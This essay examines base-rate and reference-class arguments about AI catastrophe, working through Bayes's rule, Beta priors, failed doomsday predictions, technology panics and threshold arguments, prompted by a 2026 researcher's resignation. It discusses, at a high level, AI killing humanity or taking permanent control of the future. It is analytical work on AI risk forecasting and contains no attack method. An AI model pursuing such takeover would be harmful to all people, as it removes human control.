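# Reference-class and base-rate arguments against AI catastrophe

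## How an argument from base rates works

Some AI researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. A common reply is a reference-class or base-rate argument. People who make this argument initially set aside how AI works and count how many earlier cases that resemble it, such as predictions of doom or inventions that frightened people, ended in disaster. Few did, and none ended in human extinction, so they lower their estimate of the risk from AI. Some people use the same method with other cases and get much higher estimates, and others doubt that any historical case is similar enough to count.

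### The claim in dispute

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI systems, after three years of research on training models there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported his reply that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Coxon's post soon had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

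Hubinger's figure is narrower than some of the coverage suggested. It concerns extinction, the death of all humans, while AI catastrophe includes any AI-caused event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes control of the future from it. His forecast covers ten years, but The Irish Times kept the 10% and moved the deadline to 2030, which is a much stronger claim. He was also talking about future systems, so nobody can test the forecast by examining existing products. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he called the risk from today's models low. Coxon told CNN much the same, in remarks quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

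The number was not new either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cited a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. In November the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, was still disputing the blogger Scott Alexander's odds of one in five to one in three.

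Many critics answered by pointing to past predictions and warnings. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published in Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) objected that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. For example, some early researchers expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades, but a purpose-built computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997. Ball wrote that his main objection is to the framing of the debate, not the probabilities. A New York Times article, relayed in Romanian by Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, placed Coxon last in a series of apocalyptic warnings that included climate change and Covid, and acknowledged that some of them would prove more far-sighted than others.

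The argument is older than Coxon's post. In April 2026, Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* discussed nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and pointed out that civilization had not collapsed. The bluntest version is *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It argues that the alarm over AI is only the latest in a line of panics, all of which turned out to be mistaken.

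Turning a list of past scares into a probability requires a method. The *Palladium* essay grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which deserves its own examination. The commentator Andrew Doyle cites an ecologist's failed forecast that no humans would be left on Earth by 2026, but he concludes from the failure that it has become too easy to dismiss the warnings about AI.

### The outside view and the inside view

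Forecasters who take the inside view estimate how likely an outcome is from the particulars of the case and the mechanisms at work in it. Those who take the outside view start with the record of similar cases, before looking at the particulars. These similar cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them.

A chemist takes the inside view when she uses a newly approved drug's molecular structure and trial results to predict whether it will prove unsafe. Someone who asks what share of approved drugs regulators later withdrew is taking the outside view, and doesn't need to know any chemistry. Hubinger gave an inside-view reason for his 10%, writing that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

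The case for starting with the outside view comes from research on judgment. In a 1993 essay on decisions in organizations, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote that when people apply the inside and outside views with equal intelligence and skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a ...". In *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner similarly advised starting with a base rate and then adjusting it, as the best forecasters typically do.

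Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, cites both as grounds for collecting reference classes for superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do the whole range of intellectual work). He adds three reasons of his own. People tend to anchor on a number and adjust from there, so the anchor should come from a record of similar events. They are also poor judges of probabilities close to zero or one, where a count can help. And theories about AI often have consequences that can be checked today. For example, if any intelligent agent will tend to seek resources and protect itself, then intelligent animals should do so too. He also warns that base rates often feel wrong, so that feeling alone is not a reason to reject one.

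All this support comes from problems where the right answer eventually became known. Freitas-Groff argues that a new problem calls for the approach that worked on those earlier ones. That is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation, because nobody has a scored set of extinction forecasts. A reader who thinks AI has no precedent will not accept the extrapolation.

### From a record to an estimate

Someone making this argument first chooses a reference class, and AI belongs to many. It is an invention, a product that may have defects, and an alleged extinction threat, and it may turn out to be something like a new and more intelligent species. Freitas-Groff worked through all of these, and his average for species lost to a more intelligent newcomer is over a thousand times his average for human extinction from known threats such as asteroids. Critics of the method call it reference-class tennis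 when each side answers the other's class with its own.

The next step is to count cases, which requires a fixed outcome and a fixed period. A yearly rate r, held constant for T years, gives a total risk of 1 − (1 − r)^T. Hubinger's 10% in ten years therefore corresponds to about 1.05% a year, and the same yearly rate over fifty years gives 41%. Comparing a ten-year figure with a fifty-year one, or extinction with a lesser disaster, will mislead even where there is no real disagreement. Warnings are also hard to count because, when the harm doesn't occur, the warning may have been a false alarm or people may have acted on it and averted the harm.

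The arguer then has to correct for cases that could not have entered the count. If an earlier danger had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so a history compiled by survivors contains no human extinctions, whatever the true risk was. This is called an observation selection effect. The count can also be skewed by how people select past predictions. They tend to choose frightening ones that failed over dull ones that came true, because the failures make better stories.

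The arguer adjusts for what is special about the new case only after setting a base rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in AI catastrophe, has complained that people say "outside view" to end a conversation. Freitas-Groff agrees that they should not, and treats his base rates as a starting point. He suggests adjusting them by asking what odds ratio each argument implies.

### Bayes's rule in odds form

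That suggestion is an application of Bayes's rule. Call the hypothesis H, for example "this technology will kill everyone", and call the new evidence E. The prior is the probability of H before anyone takes E into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood is how probable E would be if a given hypothesis were true. The familiar form of the rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

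Write the same equation for not-H and divide the first by the second. P(E), which is usually the hardest term to estimate, cancels:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H).

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, suppose the prior is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and the evidence is an alarm raised by specialists. If specialists raise the alarm for 90% of deadly technologies and 30% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is 3. The posterior odds are then 3 to 99, or just under 3%. If they also raise it for 90% of harmless technologies, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 1%.

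A history of false alarms pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1, so a new alarm raises the estimate less, but it does not push the estimate below where it stood before the alarm. An alarm would lower the estimate only if specialists were more likely to sound it over a harmless technology than over a deadly one, which few critics claim.

An arguer can also use the same history by taking "technologies that people said would end the world" as the reference class and counting how many did. The prior then already accounts for the warning, so using the warning again as evidence for H would count it twice.

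### The estimate after no events

Human extinction has never happened, so its observed frequency is zero however many cases we count. Zero is useless as a prior because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero, so no evidence can raise the estimate.

Statisticians avoid this by treating the underlying rate as uncertain. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b describes what someone believes about the rate before counting, and its average is a / (a + b). After n cases with k events, the average becomes (a + k) / (a + b + n). For inventions, Freitas-Groff uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which amounts to entering half an event and half a non-event in the ledger before the count begins. With k = 0 the estimate is

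0.5 / (n + 1).

Ten cases without an event give an estimate of 0.5/11, or about 4.5%. A hundred give 0.5/101, or about 0.5%. The estimate shrinks as the record lengthens but never reaches zero, because the half-event stays in the numerator however large n becomes. A nonzero estimate makes sense because a hundred cases without an event can't rule out a true rate of one in a thousand, which would produce such a record about 90% of the time.

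The formula assumes that every case carries the same risk, that the cases are independent, and that the new case resembles the earlier ones. Its result also depends on the prior. A flat Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, gives 1/(n + 2), or 8.3% after ten cases and 1% after a hundred, roughly double the earlier estimates. Freitas-Groff lists this dependence among the reasons to distrust his result for inventions.

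The definition of a "case" matters even more. His estimates of the chance that a threatening invention causes extinction run from 0.61% to 6.33%. Solving his formula for the number of cases gives 81 inventions counted singly for the low figure and about seven broad categories for the high one. Grouping the inventions therefore raises the estimated risk about tenfold without any new evidence. He also calculated how high the true rate would have to be for a record with no extinctions to have less than a 1% chance of occurring. That threshold is 5.53% for the long list and 48.7% for the short one, so surviving seven cases rules out only very high rates.

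Together, the two tools show how the dispute over Hubinger's number depends on which list of cases is used. After a hundred clean cases, the prior odds are 1 to 201, and reaching 10% takes evidence about 22 times likelier if the danger is real than if it is not. After ten clean cases, the odds are 1 to 21, and a ratio of 2.3 is enough. (This assumes that all the risk per invention falls within Hubinger's ten years, which slightly favors his side.) Someone who accepts the short list can therefore reach 10% with fairly weak inside-view arguments, while someone who accepts the long list needs strong ones.

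Some critics reject the whole exercise. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a track record of predicting one. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND says such forecasts are "better understood as prophecies". The formula supports part of this objection. For a class that contains only AI systems powerful enough to kill everyone, n is 0 and the estimate is 50%, which is just the prior. An informative estimate has to come from a wider class, and whoever uses it has to argue that the members of that class resemble such AI systems.

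### The records

Seven kinds of record are relevant. They are used at different points in the calculation, and much confusion comes from using one kind where another belongs.

| Record | Question it can help answer | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Failed predictions of the end of the world | How often have people announced the end and been wrong? | Likelihood ratio of a warning |
| Histories of technology panics | How did public alarm compare with the harm that followed? | Likelihood ratio of public alarm |
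| Audits of past warnings | How many warnings were right, and how often did people act in time? | Likelihood ratio of a warning, with the successes counted too |
| Humanity's long survival | How high can the yearly risk of extinction have been? | Prior, chiefly for dangers from nature |
| Nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies | How close did earlier inventions come to catastrophe, and what stopped it? | Prior for inventions |
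| Experiments and surveys on risk | Do people overrate dangers that are new and dreaded? | Trust in anyone's adjustments, for or against |
| Scored forecasts of technology | How well do forecasters predict when a technology arrives and what it changes? | Trust in inside-view forecasts |

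## Lists of failed predictions of the end of the world

Critics of AI warnings most often cite the record of failed predictions that the end was near. Several writers listed such predictions in the weeks after Coxon resigned. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, described the history of technology as full of apocalyptic warnings, and The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) called "the end of the world is nigh" one of humanity's oldest catch cries.

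### The argument as its users make it

The political scientist John Mueller published one of the longer lists ten days after the resignation, in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). He starts after the First World War, when a British prime minister and many others declared that chemical weapons would wipe out European civilization in the next war. Armies almost never used them in that war. Soon after it, H. G. Wells announced the end of "everything we call life", the diplomat Joseph Grew called a war with the Soviet Union certain, and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected a war greater than the one that had just ended. Predictions of nuclear war followed, and then alarm about Japan, China and terrorism. As those threats subsided, Mueller writes, "cosmic alarmists were left with AI".

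Mueller's examples carry some weight because several of these people were leading figures in their fields and had reasons that educated readers found convincing. People with similar credentials now warn about AI. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". If eminent people with good arguments have so often been wrong about the end of civilization, eminence is a poor reason to believe today's warnings.

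The essayist in Palladium noticed the same pattern and traced it to the years after the First World War, when the fear that technology would destroy civilization first became popular. The fear did not arrive with the first factories, or after the 1860s, when trains, mass production and electric light changed daily life in the cities. Intellectuals did worry that coal would run out, but the public took almost no notice. Since becoming popular, the fear has moved from one technology to another. The essayist concludes that something about modern society produces these predictions, whatever the merits of each one.

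In *The Doom Franchise*, Ben Recht (2026), a computer scientist who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, argues that charts and simulations make predictions of doom persuasive by giving an old kind of prophecy a false look of objectivity. He compares forecasters in the 1970s, who extended exponential population growth to the point of human extinction, with those who now do the same with machine intelligence. He also thinks that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a widely read story of runaway AI progress, are "design documents, not forecasts", because they repeat what engineers, executives and investors say they intend to build.

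That last point does not make AI any safer. If companies with trillions of dollars are working from the scenario, it is more likely to come true than an outsider's guess, and Recht says that the technologists' desires are what should scare people. He is disputing the authority that forecasters claim. The economist Jeffrey Miron makes a more straightforward base-rate argument in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, where he recalls the mass unemployment that people wrongly expected from automation in the 1960s. He grants that this time may be different, "but we would bet against it".

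### What the predictions were

The entries on these lists differ a good deal in what they predicted, and few of them predicted extinction.

| Prediction | By when | What happened | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Religious prophecy** | | | |
| Followers of the preacher William Miller: Christ returns and fire cleanses the Earth | 22 October 1844 | Nothing | No, the saved would live on |
| **War** | | | |
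| A British prime minister and others, after 1918: European civilization wiped out | The next war | The war came and European civilization survived it | No |
| H. G. Wells, 1945: the end of "everything we call life" | "Close at hand" | Life went on | Apparently |
| Bertrand Russell, 1963: odds of three to one against human survival | The end of the century | No nuclear war | Yes |
| Hans Morgenthau, 1979: a strategic nuclear war | No date | No such war so far | No |
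| Jonathan Schell, *The Fate of the Earth*, 1982: extinction unless people abolish nuclear weapons | "Soon" | Neither | Yes, with a condition |
| **Scarcity** | | | |
| Paul Ehrlich, *The Population Bomb*, 1968: mass famine | The 1970s | World population more than doubled without the famines he predicted | No |
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972: population and industry collapse if growth continues unchanged | Within a century | The deadline is 2072 | No |

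Religious prophecies are the easiest to check because preachers often gave a date, but they are also the least like Hubinger's forecast. Miller's followers got their date from the Bible, so its failure is evidence against that way of calculating dates and has little to do with machine learning. Palladium points out that such believers also expected a permanent utopia to follow. Critics reply that secular forecasts follow the same plot as religious ones. An essay from the Social Science Research Council divides apocalyptic stories into stages, from a corrupt present through prophecy and tribulation to a climax in which humanity's survival is at stake, and applies them to AI. The resemblance may help explain why people find the AI story gripping, but a real danger could also follow that plot.

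The war forecasts are closer to predictions of AI catastrophe because they concern technology, but many were vaguer than they seem in short quotations. According to Palladium, most writers between the world wars named no particular weapon and left open whether civilization would save itself. Some correctly predicted the bombing of cities but were wrong about how decisive it would be.

Morgenthau, one of the founders of the academic study of international relations, was more definite, but he was speaking privately. Francis Boyle, a law professor who had studied under him, recounts the conversation in *2011 prospects for humanity*. Boyle visited Morgenthau at home on 10 November 1979, eight months before Morgenthau died, and asked him about the future. Morgenthau replied that the world was moving "ineluctably towards a third world war" and that he believed nothing could prevent it. He did not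 expect to live to see the war, but was afraid that Boyle, who was 29, might. Morgenthau did not predict extinction, and the phrase "cataclysmic demise of the human race" is Boyle's.

Only Russell, the philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, gave both a probability and a deadline for extinction, so his forecast is the best match in the table for Hubinger's. He revised it several times. In February 1958, according to a news agency report reprinted in International Socialist Review (1958), he gave humanity an even chance of lasting another forty years. When a correspondent made this sound more pessimistic the next year, Russell (1959) objected that he had called extinction and survival equally likely. In October 1961 he told a rally in London that they would be lucky if any of them were alive in a year.

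After the Cuban missile crisis had passed, the interviewer for Playboy's *Bertrand Russell* (1963) reminded him of that speech. Russell answered that the world had been extremely lucky, and he now put the odds at "about three to one against survival" to the end of the century. Asked what a nuclear war would do, he called himself uninformed but said that, at a minimum, it would kill half the people of America and Russia and everyone in Western Europe and Britain. That would have been the worst disaster in history, but most of humanity would have survived, so his odds of extinction required a much deadlier war.

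If the yearly risk is constant, even odds over forty years imply a risk of about 1.7% a year. Odds of three to one against survival over the 38 years left in the century in 1963 imply about 3.6% a year, more than three times the yearly rate implied by Hubinger's 10% in a decade. Russell therefore made a much bolder claim than Hubinger, and the century ended without a nuclear war.

The clearest failure among the forecasts of scarcity is Ehrlich's. Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, opened his book by announcing that the battle to feed humanity was over. He also said that "the end" would come within fifteen years, a deadline that passed in the 1980s. Big Think (2023) points out that the world had 3.5 billion people in 1968 and has over 8 billion now, and that farming became productive enough to feed them. Recht groups Ehrlich's forecast with *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model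 called World3 to simulate population, industry and resources. *The Limits to Growth* warned of collapse within a hundred years if growth continued unchanged. That period has not ended, so critics cannot yet count the forecast as a failure, although they can attack the model.

### How much a failed warning counts against the next one

The previous section's example, in which a warning raised an estimate from 1% to just under 3%, is easier to connect with these lists as a count. A set of 1,000 possible threats could have 10 real ones, and people warn about 9 of those 10.

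If people also warn about 30% of the 990 false threats, they give 297 false warnings. A threat that someone has warned about has a 9 in 306 chance of being real, or about 2.9%. If they warn about 90% of the false threats, they give 891 false warnings, and the chance is 9 in 900, or 1%, the same as it was before any warning.

In the first case 97% of warnings are false, compared with 99% in the second. The two lists of failures would look almost the same to a historian, although a warning nearly triples the estimate in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second. To tell the cases apart, she would have to count the harmless developments that nobody called the end of the world, which never appear on a list of failed predictions.

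In Palladium's history, trains, mass production and electric light transformed society without causing popular fear of an apocalypse, so people do not issue such warnings about everything. The Irish Times' claim that dire predictions have accompanied every "so-called dangerous advance" is circular, because an advance gets called dangerous when somebody makes a dire prediction about it. Since 1918, though, warnings have been much more common, and the figure for false threats may have risen from something like 30% towards 90%. Pitcher also suspects a commercial motive, saying that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry announces that it will kill everyone, because the attention brings in investment. If he is right, the industry would issue warnings whether or not the danger was real, so they should not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

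Even then the estimate stays at 1%, and a critic who wants to go lower has to defend a lower prior.

The list might supply that prior if the reference class is "threats that people said would end civilization", which is roughly how Miron uses the list. The formula from the previous section gives 0.5/(n + 1) after n failures, so the estimate falls below 1% only after fifty failed predictions. Mueller quotes six people or groups from the two world wars and the Cold War, and six failures give 7.1%, which is not far below Hubinger's figure.

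All this applies to people who have only the warning to go on. Someone who has examined Hubinger's reasons can judge them directly, and learns little more from knowing that he issued a warning. *Memetic Judo #1*, an online post written to answer the "doomsday prophet" objection, accepts the argument as valid but weak, a rule of thumb for people who have not looked at the evidence. A critic can reply that many of Russell's readers also looked at his reasons and found them convincing. So the list also gives people reason to be wary of trusting their own judgment of a frightening argument.

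### Problems with the lists

People who compile these lists usually know how each prediction turned out before they include it. In his CSIS essay, James Lewis cites a pundit who in 2019 expected the next pandemic to kill tens of millions of people very quickly. Covid-19 followed almost at once, and Lewis puts its death toll at 7 million over three years. He counts this as a failed prediction, but another compiler could say the pundit rightly warned of a pandemic and overestimated the deaths.

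A different rule for choosing entries gives a different list. In a passage he contributed to *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo considers only warnings that many experts in the relevant field supported, and comes up with four. He judges the Malthusian fear of overpopulation false, but thinks the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war were real dangers that people wholly or partly averted. Petillo says he worked from memory, so his sample is no better than Mueller's. Critics can also point out that no list contains a case in which humanity died out, whatever rule is used to choose the entries.

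Nuclear war is the hardest case for these lists because their compilers disagree about it. Lewis leaves it off his list of imaginary catastrophes and calls nuclear weapons the only technology yet built that could cause an existential catastrophe. In his view, Russell and Schell were warning about a real threat. Mueller treats their warnings as alarmism and refers to "supposedly civilization-ending" weapons. But he also quotes with approval a New York Times editorial that argued society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If such restraint prevented nuclear war, the warnings were about a real danger.

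The predictions also overlap, so a list of them contains fewer independent failures than entries. Mueller's six quotations concern two main threats, a second world war and a third. Counting two failures instead of six raises the estimate from 7.1% to 16.7%. Russell's repeated forecasts were likewise about a single danger, so the world's survival refutes either all of them or none.

Copying also weakens the AI warnings. Recht describes forecasts of AI doom as snapshots of a mood built up through online posts and meetups. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company, and people who worry about AI tend to read the same books. A critic should not count these warnings as independent, just as people who defend them should not let Mueller count every Cold War pessimist separately.

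*Memetic Judo #1* raises the objection most specific to extinction, which is that a forecast of extinction can come true only once, so any survivor's list will contain only failures. This is correct, but it applies to only three of the eight predictions in the table. People would have lived to write about Ehrlich's famines or the ruin of European civilization. Those failed predictions are evidence about how well people foresee collapse, though they are less direct evidence about extinction.

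### The complaint that a 10% forecast cannot fail

Mueller thinks today's forecasters have learned from Morgenthau's mistake. Morgenthau said nothing could prevent the war, and his credibility suffered as the years passed without it. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade avoids that risk, because if people are still here in ten years, Mueller writes, the forecaster can claim to have been "90 percent right".

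He is right that a safe decade would barely weaken the forecast. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or zero. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability of the 10% view falls only from 50% to 47%. The same calculation lowers the probability of Russell's view much more. Someone who in 1963 gave equal weight to his 75% and to no risk should have lowered the probability of Russell's view to 20% by the end of the century. This ignores, for simplicity, that nobody could have recorded the other outcome.

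But if humanity survives the decade, a rival who gave catastrophe a 1% chance will have done better than the forecaster who said 10%, so survival would not make that forecaster "90 percent right" in any meaningful sense. The difference is small for a single forecast, and it takes many forecasts to show who is reliable. The 1% forecast is even harder to discredit, since only a catastrophe would count heavily against it and nobody would be left to point out the error. Mueller's complaint applies better to Hubinger's wording, because "more than 10%" covers every probability from just above 10% to certainty, so nobody can score it properly.

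The alternative to giving a probability is to sound certain, as Morgenthau did, which is worse if the forecaster is unsure. Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, makes a more useful demand. Big Think quotes him asking how many years the world has to continue without ending before a prophet admits that the reason was wrong. At 90, Ehrlich still said that he had only got the dates wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by saying in advance which events, short of the catastrophe, would change the estimate.

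Russell did not think his case depended on high odds. In a passage from his autobiography quoted in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, he wrote that extermination is the worst possible result, so even a small probability of it should deter governments from a policy that allows it. Anyone who accepts this could give up the three-to-one odds and still oppose the arms race. Similarly, a critic who lowers Hubinger's 10% to 1% may not have changed what governments ought to do.

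### When the danger grows with each step

Critics also cite failed warnings about AI itself. They say safety advocates feared earlier models that turned out to be harmless, and now fear the next ones. Scott Alexander answers this in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a patient who takes 100 mg of an experimental drug against a doctor's advice and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 mg, and later against 500 mg, but the patient takes both doses without harm. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had warned only that nobody knew the earlier doses were safe, not that they would kill.

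Alexander then shows that a safe step is only weak evidence against a warning that gave each step a small chance of disaster. His example is the fear that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if the United States sent Ukraine more powerful arms. On one theory, each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear attack, and on the other it has none. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three deliveries pass safely should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability, because the chance of three safe deliveries under that theory is 0.98³, or about 94%.

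He does not excuse every repeated warning. His character Penny Panic says before each election that a Republican victory will bring dictatorship. Nothing makes the chance rise from one election to the next, so her failures should count against her, and heavily so if she claimed to be nearly certain. Suppose she says 90%, and a listener who thinks the chance is close to zero trusts her judgment as much as his own. The listener's estimate starts at 45%. After three Republican victories without a dictatorship, it should fall to 0.09%.

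Alexander groups AI with the drug because AI's power keeps increasing. *Memetic Judo #1* cites a similar argument by Connor Leahy, based on the history of weapons. Leahy argues that the most damage people can do has grown from that of a club to that of a nuclear arsenal, and that if it keeps growing, it will eventually encompass the whole Earth. Like the lists of failed predictions, this argument relies on a historical record, but it supports the prediction of catastrophe.

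The drug example assumes that a deadly dose exists, but a sceptic about AI catastrophe doubts that AI has an equivalent. Suppose instead that a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that all ten dose levels of a drug are safe, and a 90% chance that it first becomes deadly at one of them, with each level equally likely.

| Safe doses so far | Chance that a deadly level exists | Chance that the next dose is deadly |
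|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

The patient is right that each safe dose should make the doctor less sure that the drug is dangerous at all, but it should also make her more worried about the next dose. This added worry depends on there being only ten dose levels. If there were a thousand, nine safe doses would change almost nothing, and nobody knows how many steps there are for AI.

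Alexander's case for a threshold is also stronger for harm in general than for AI catastrophe. He says it would be surprising if AI in 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists. Most people would agree, but an AI could do both without being able to kill everyone or take permanent control.

Ehrlich's failed prediction of famine shows another limit of these lists. A fixed food supply could have fed only so many people, and each additional billion would have brought the world closer to that number. But farmers raised the food supply faster than the population grew. The corresponding question for AI is whether people's ability to control these systems will grow as fast as the systems' power, and the failure of old predictions about famine and war does not settle it.

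## Historical studies of technology panics

Many of the scares that people cite against AI warnings were about technology ruining the young, not ending the world. Over the past three centuries, parents, doctors and politicians had this worry about novels, radio, comic books and video games, and most people now find the older worries funny. Such an episode is usually called a technology panic, meaning widespread public alarm out of proportion to the harm a new technology does. If nearly every popular technology causes a panic, public alarm about AI is poor evidence that AI is dangerous.

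### Orben's cycle

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), opens with a 1941 study of radio. Mary Preston, an American pediatrician, examined hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and reported that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She likened them to alcoholics and found that the heavier users were more nervous and less healthy. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million by 1940. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio drama.

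She finds similar complaints about one technology after another.

| Technology | What people feared for the young |
|---|---|
| Novels, 18th century | Reading addiction, recklessness, immorality |
| Radio, 1930s and 1940s | Addiction, anxiety, poor health |
| Comic books, 1950s | Maladjustment, delinquency |
| Television, from the mid-20th century | Violence |
| Video games, around 2000 | Aggression |
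| Smartphones and social media, 2010s | Addiction, depression |

Orben explains the repetition with a four-stage cycle. She names it after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a boulder uphill forever because it always rolled back down.

In the first stage of the cycle, a panic forms. A technology becomes popular enough to fill much of young people's free time, and adults assume that it will change society whatever anyone does. In one study she cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. Adults then blame the technology for a trend that already troubled them, as critics of television did with teenage violence. Critics usually worry that the technology will corrupt other people, not themselves.

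In the second stage politicians take up the cause, which lets them defend children against an industry and avoid harder subjects such as inequality. They leave the search for a solution to scientists. In 1954, for example, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for making children maladjusted. His work helped bring about laws restricting the comics, but adolescent aggression remained a problem.

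In Orben's third stage, scientists reinvent the wheel. They have no shared theory of how media affect people, so what they learned about radio doesn't carry over to television. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole, and only later ask which children are harmed and by which content. Film researchers were already studying differences by age and sex in 1933, but their successors returned to the cruder question for video games and again for smartphones.

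The research takes so long that a newer technology arrives before it produces answers. In the fourth stage, the public and politicians turn to the newer technology, researchers follow, and the cycle restarts. Orben concludes that "in none of these cases does evidence ameliorate society's concerns", because people move on.

### Why the cycle does not show that the fears were false

Orben defines a technology panic as a period when the general population is intensely worried about a technology. Her definition doesn't require the worry to be exaggerated, so justified worry would also count. A critic who cites her cases as a list of false alarms has to show separately that each one was false.

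The way the panics ended doesn't show whether the technologies were harmful either. If people stop worrying about radio because television has arrived, they would have stopped whether or not radio harmed anyone. The fading of a panic is therefore weak evidence that the technology was harmless, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Familiarity may also help panics fade, as the title of a study of beliefs about technological harm, *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, suggests.

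There is direct evidence about some of Orben's cases. An American task force called television violence a major contributory factor in the country's violence, but Orben says important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. Her own research, according to the online magazine Future, found that using digital technology shifts young people's well-being by less than half a percent, about as much as eating potatoes. These studies give a reason to think that people overrated the harm, and that reason doesn't depend on earlier panics, such as the one about radio.

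Orben writes that truly harmful technologies may not exist yet but that it is only a matter of time, and she wants researchers to spot them sooner. One of her reasons is David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's bad effects are plain, society has built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. She therefore discusses having a panel of experts recommend policies before the evidence is complete, while other researchers watch the results and correct mistakes.

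Some who promote Orben's work draw a simpler lesson from it. The podcast *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), from the Washington think tank ITIF, blames "generations of fear mongers" for alarm over everything from books and bicycles to email.

### The pattern applied to AI

In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue that extreme language about AI pushes politicians into rules that would stifle useful inventions. The Abundance Institute, where Barkley directs public policy, published the paper. It lists signs of a "technopanic": talk of godlike powers and end times, allusions to *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and silence about the drawbacks of those controls. These signs describe how someone argues, and a sound warning could show all of them. Weiss-Blatt et al. acknowledge that the label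 does not mean a technology is harmless.

Its evidence about incentives is more useful. A Guardian editor who had collected essays on how AI might destroy the world reported that worst cases drew five times as many readers as best cases. The New York Times ran a profile of Anthropic's anxious staff on the day the company launched a new chatbot. When researchers interviewed early signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, most did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Treating every signature as a belief in a serious risk of extinction therefore overstates how many signatories held that belief.

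*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* makes a more cautious version of the argument. It notes that portable cameras, drones and wearable devices all caused alarm about privacy before people got used to them, and says there would be precedent if at least some concerns about AI faded in the same way. Orben's cases support that limited claim. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) goes further and says predictions of disaster are wrong.

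The CSIS essay also traces the fear to films made after 1945, such as *On the Beach*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla*, which taught audiences that uncontrolled science threatens humanity. It adds that later shocks, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2008 financial crisis, weakened people's faith that democracies can manage change. This history may well explain why people were receptive to the warnings. But the origin of a fear is a poor guide to its accuracy, since the films grew out of fear of nuclear weapons, which the same essay regards as a real existential danger.

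### Grey goo and "Frankenfood"

Two other scares resemble the fear of AI more closely than the radio scare does, because people feared physical harm. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including more assemblers. If each one took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, the number would double 36 times in ten hours, turning one assembler into about 69 billion. With enough raw material, the copies would outweigh the Earth within two days, though Drexler noted that they would run out long before then. He spent a couple of paragraphs on the possibility that such machines might escape and consume the living world, which he called "gray goo".

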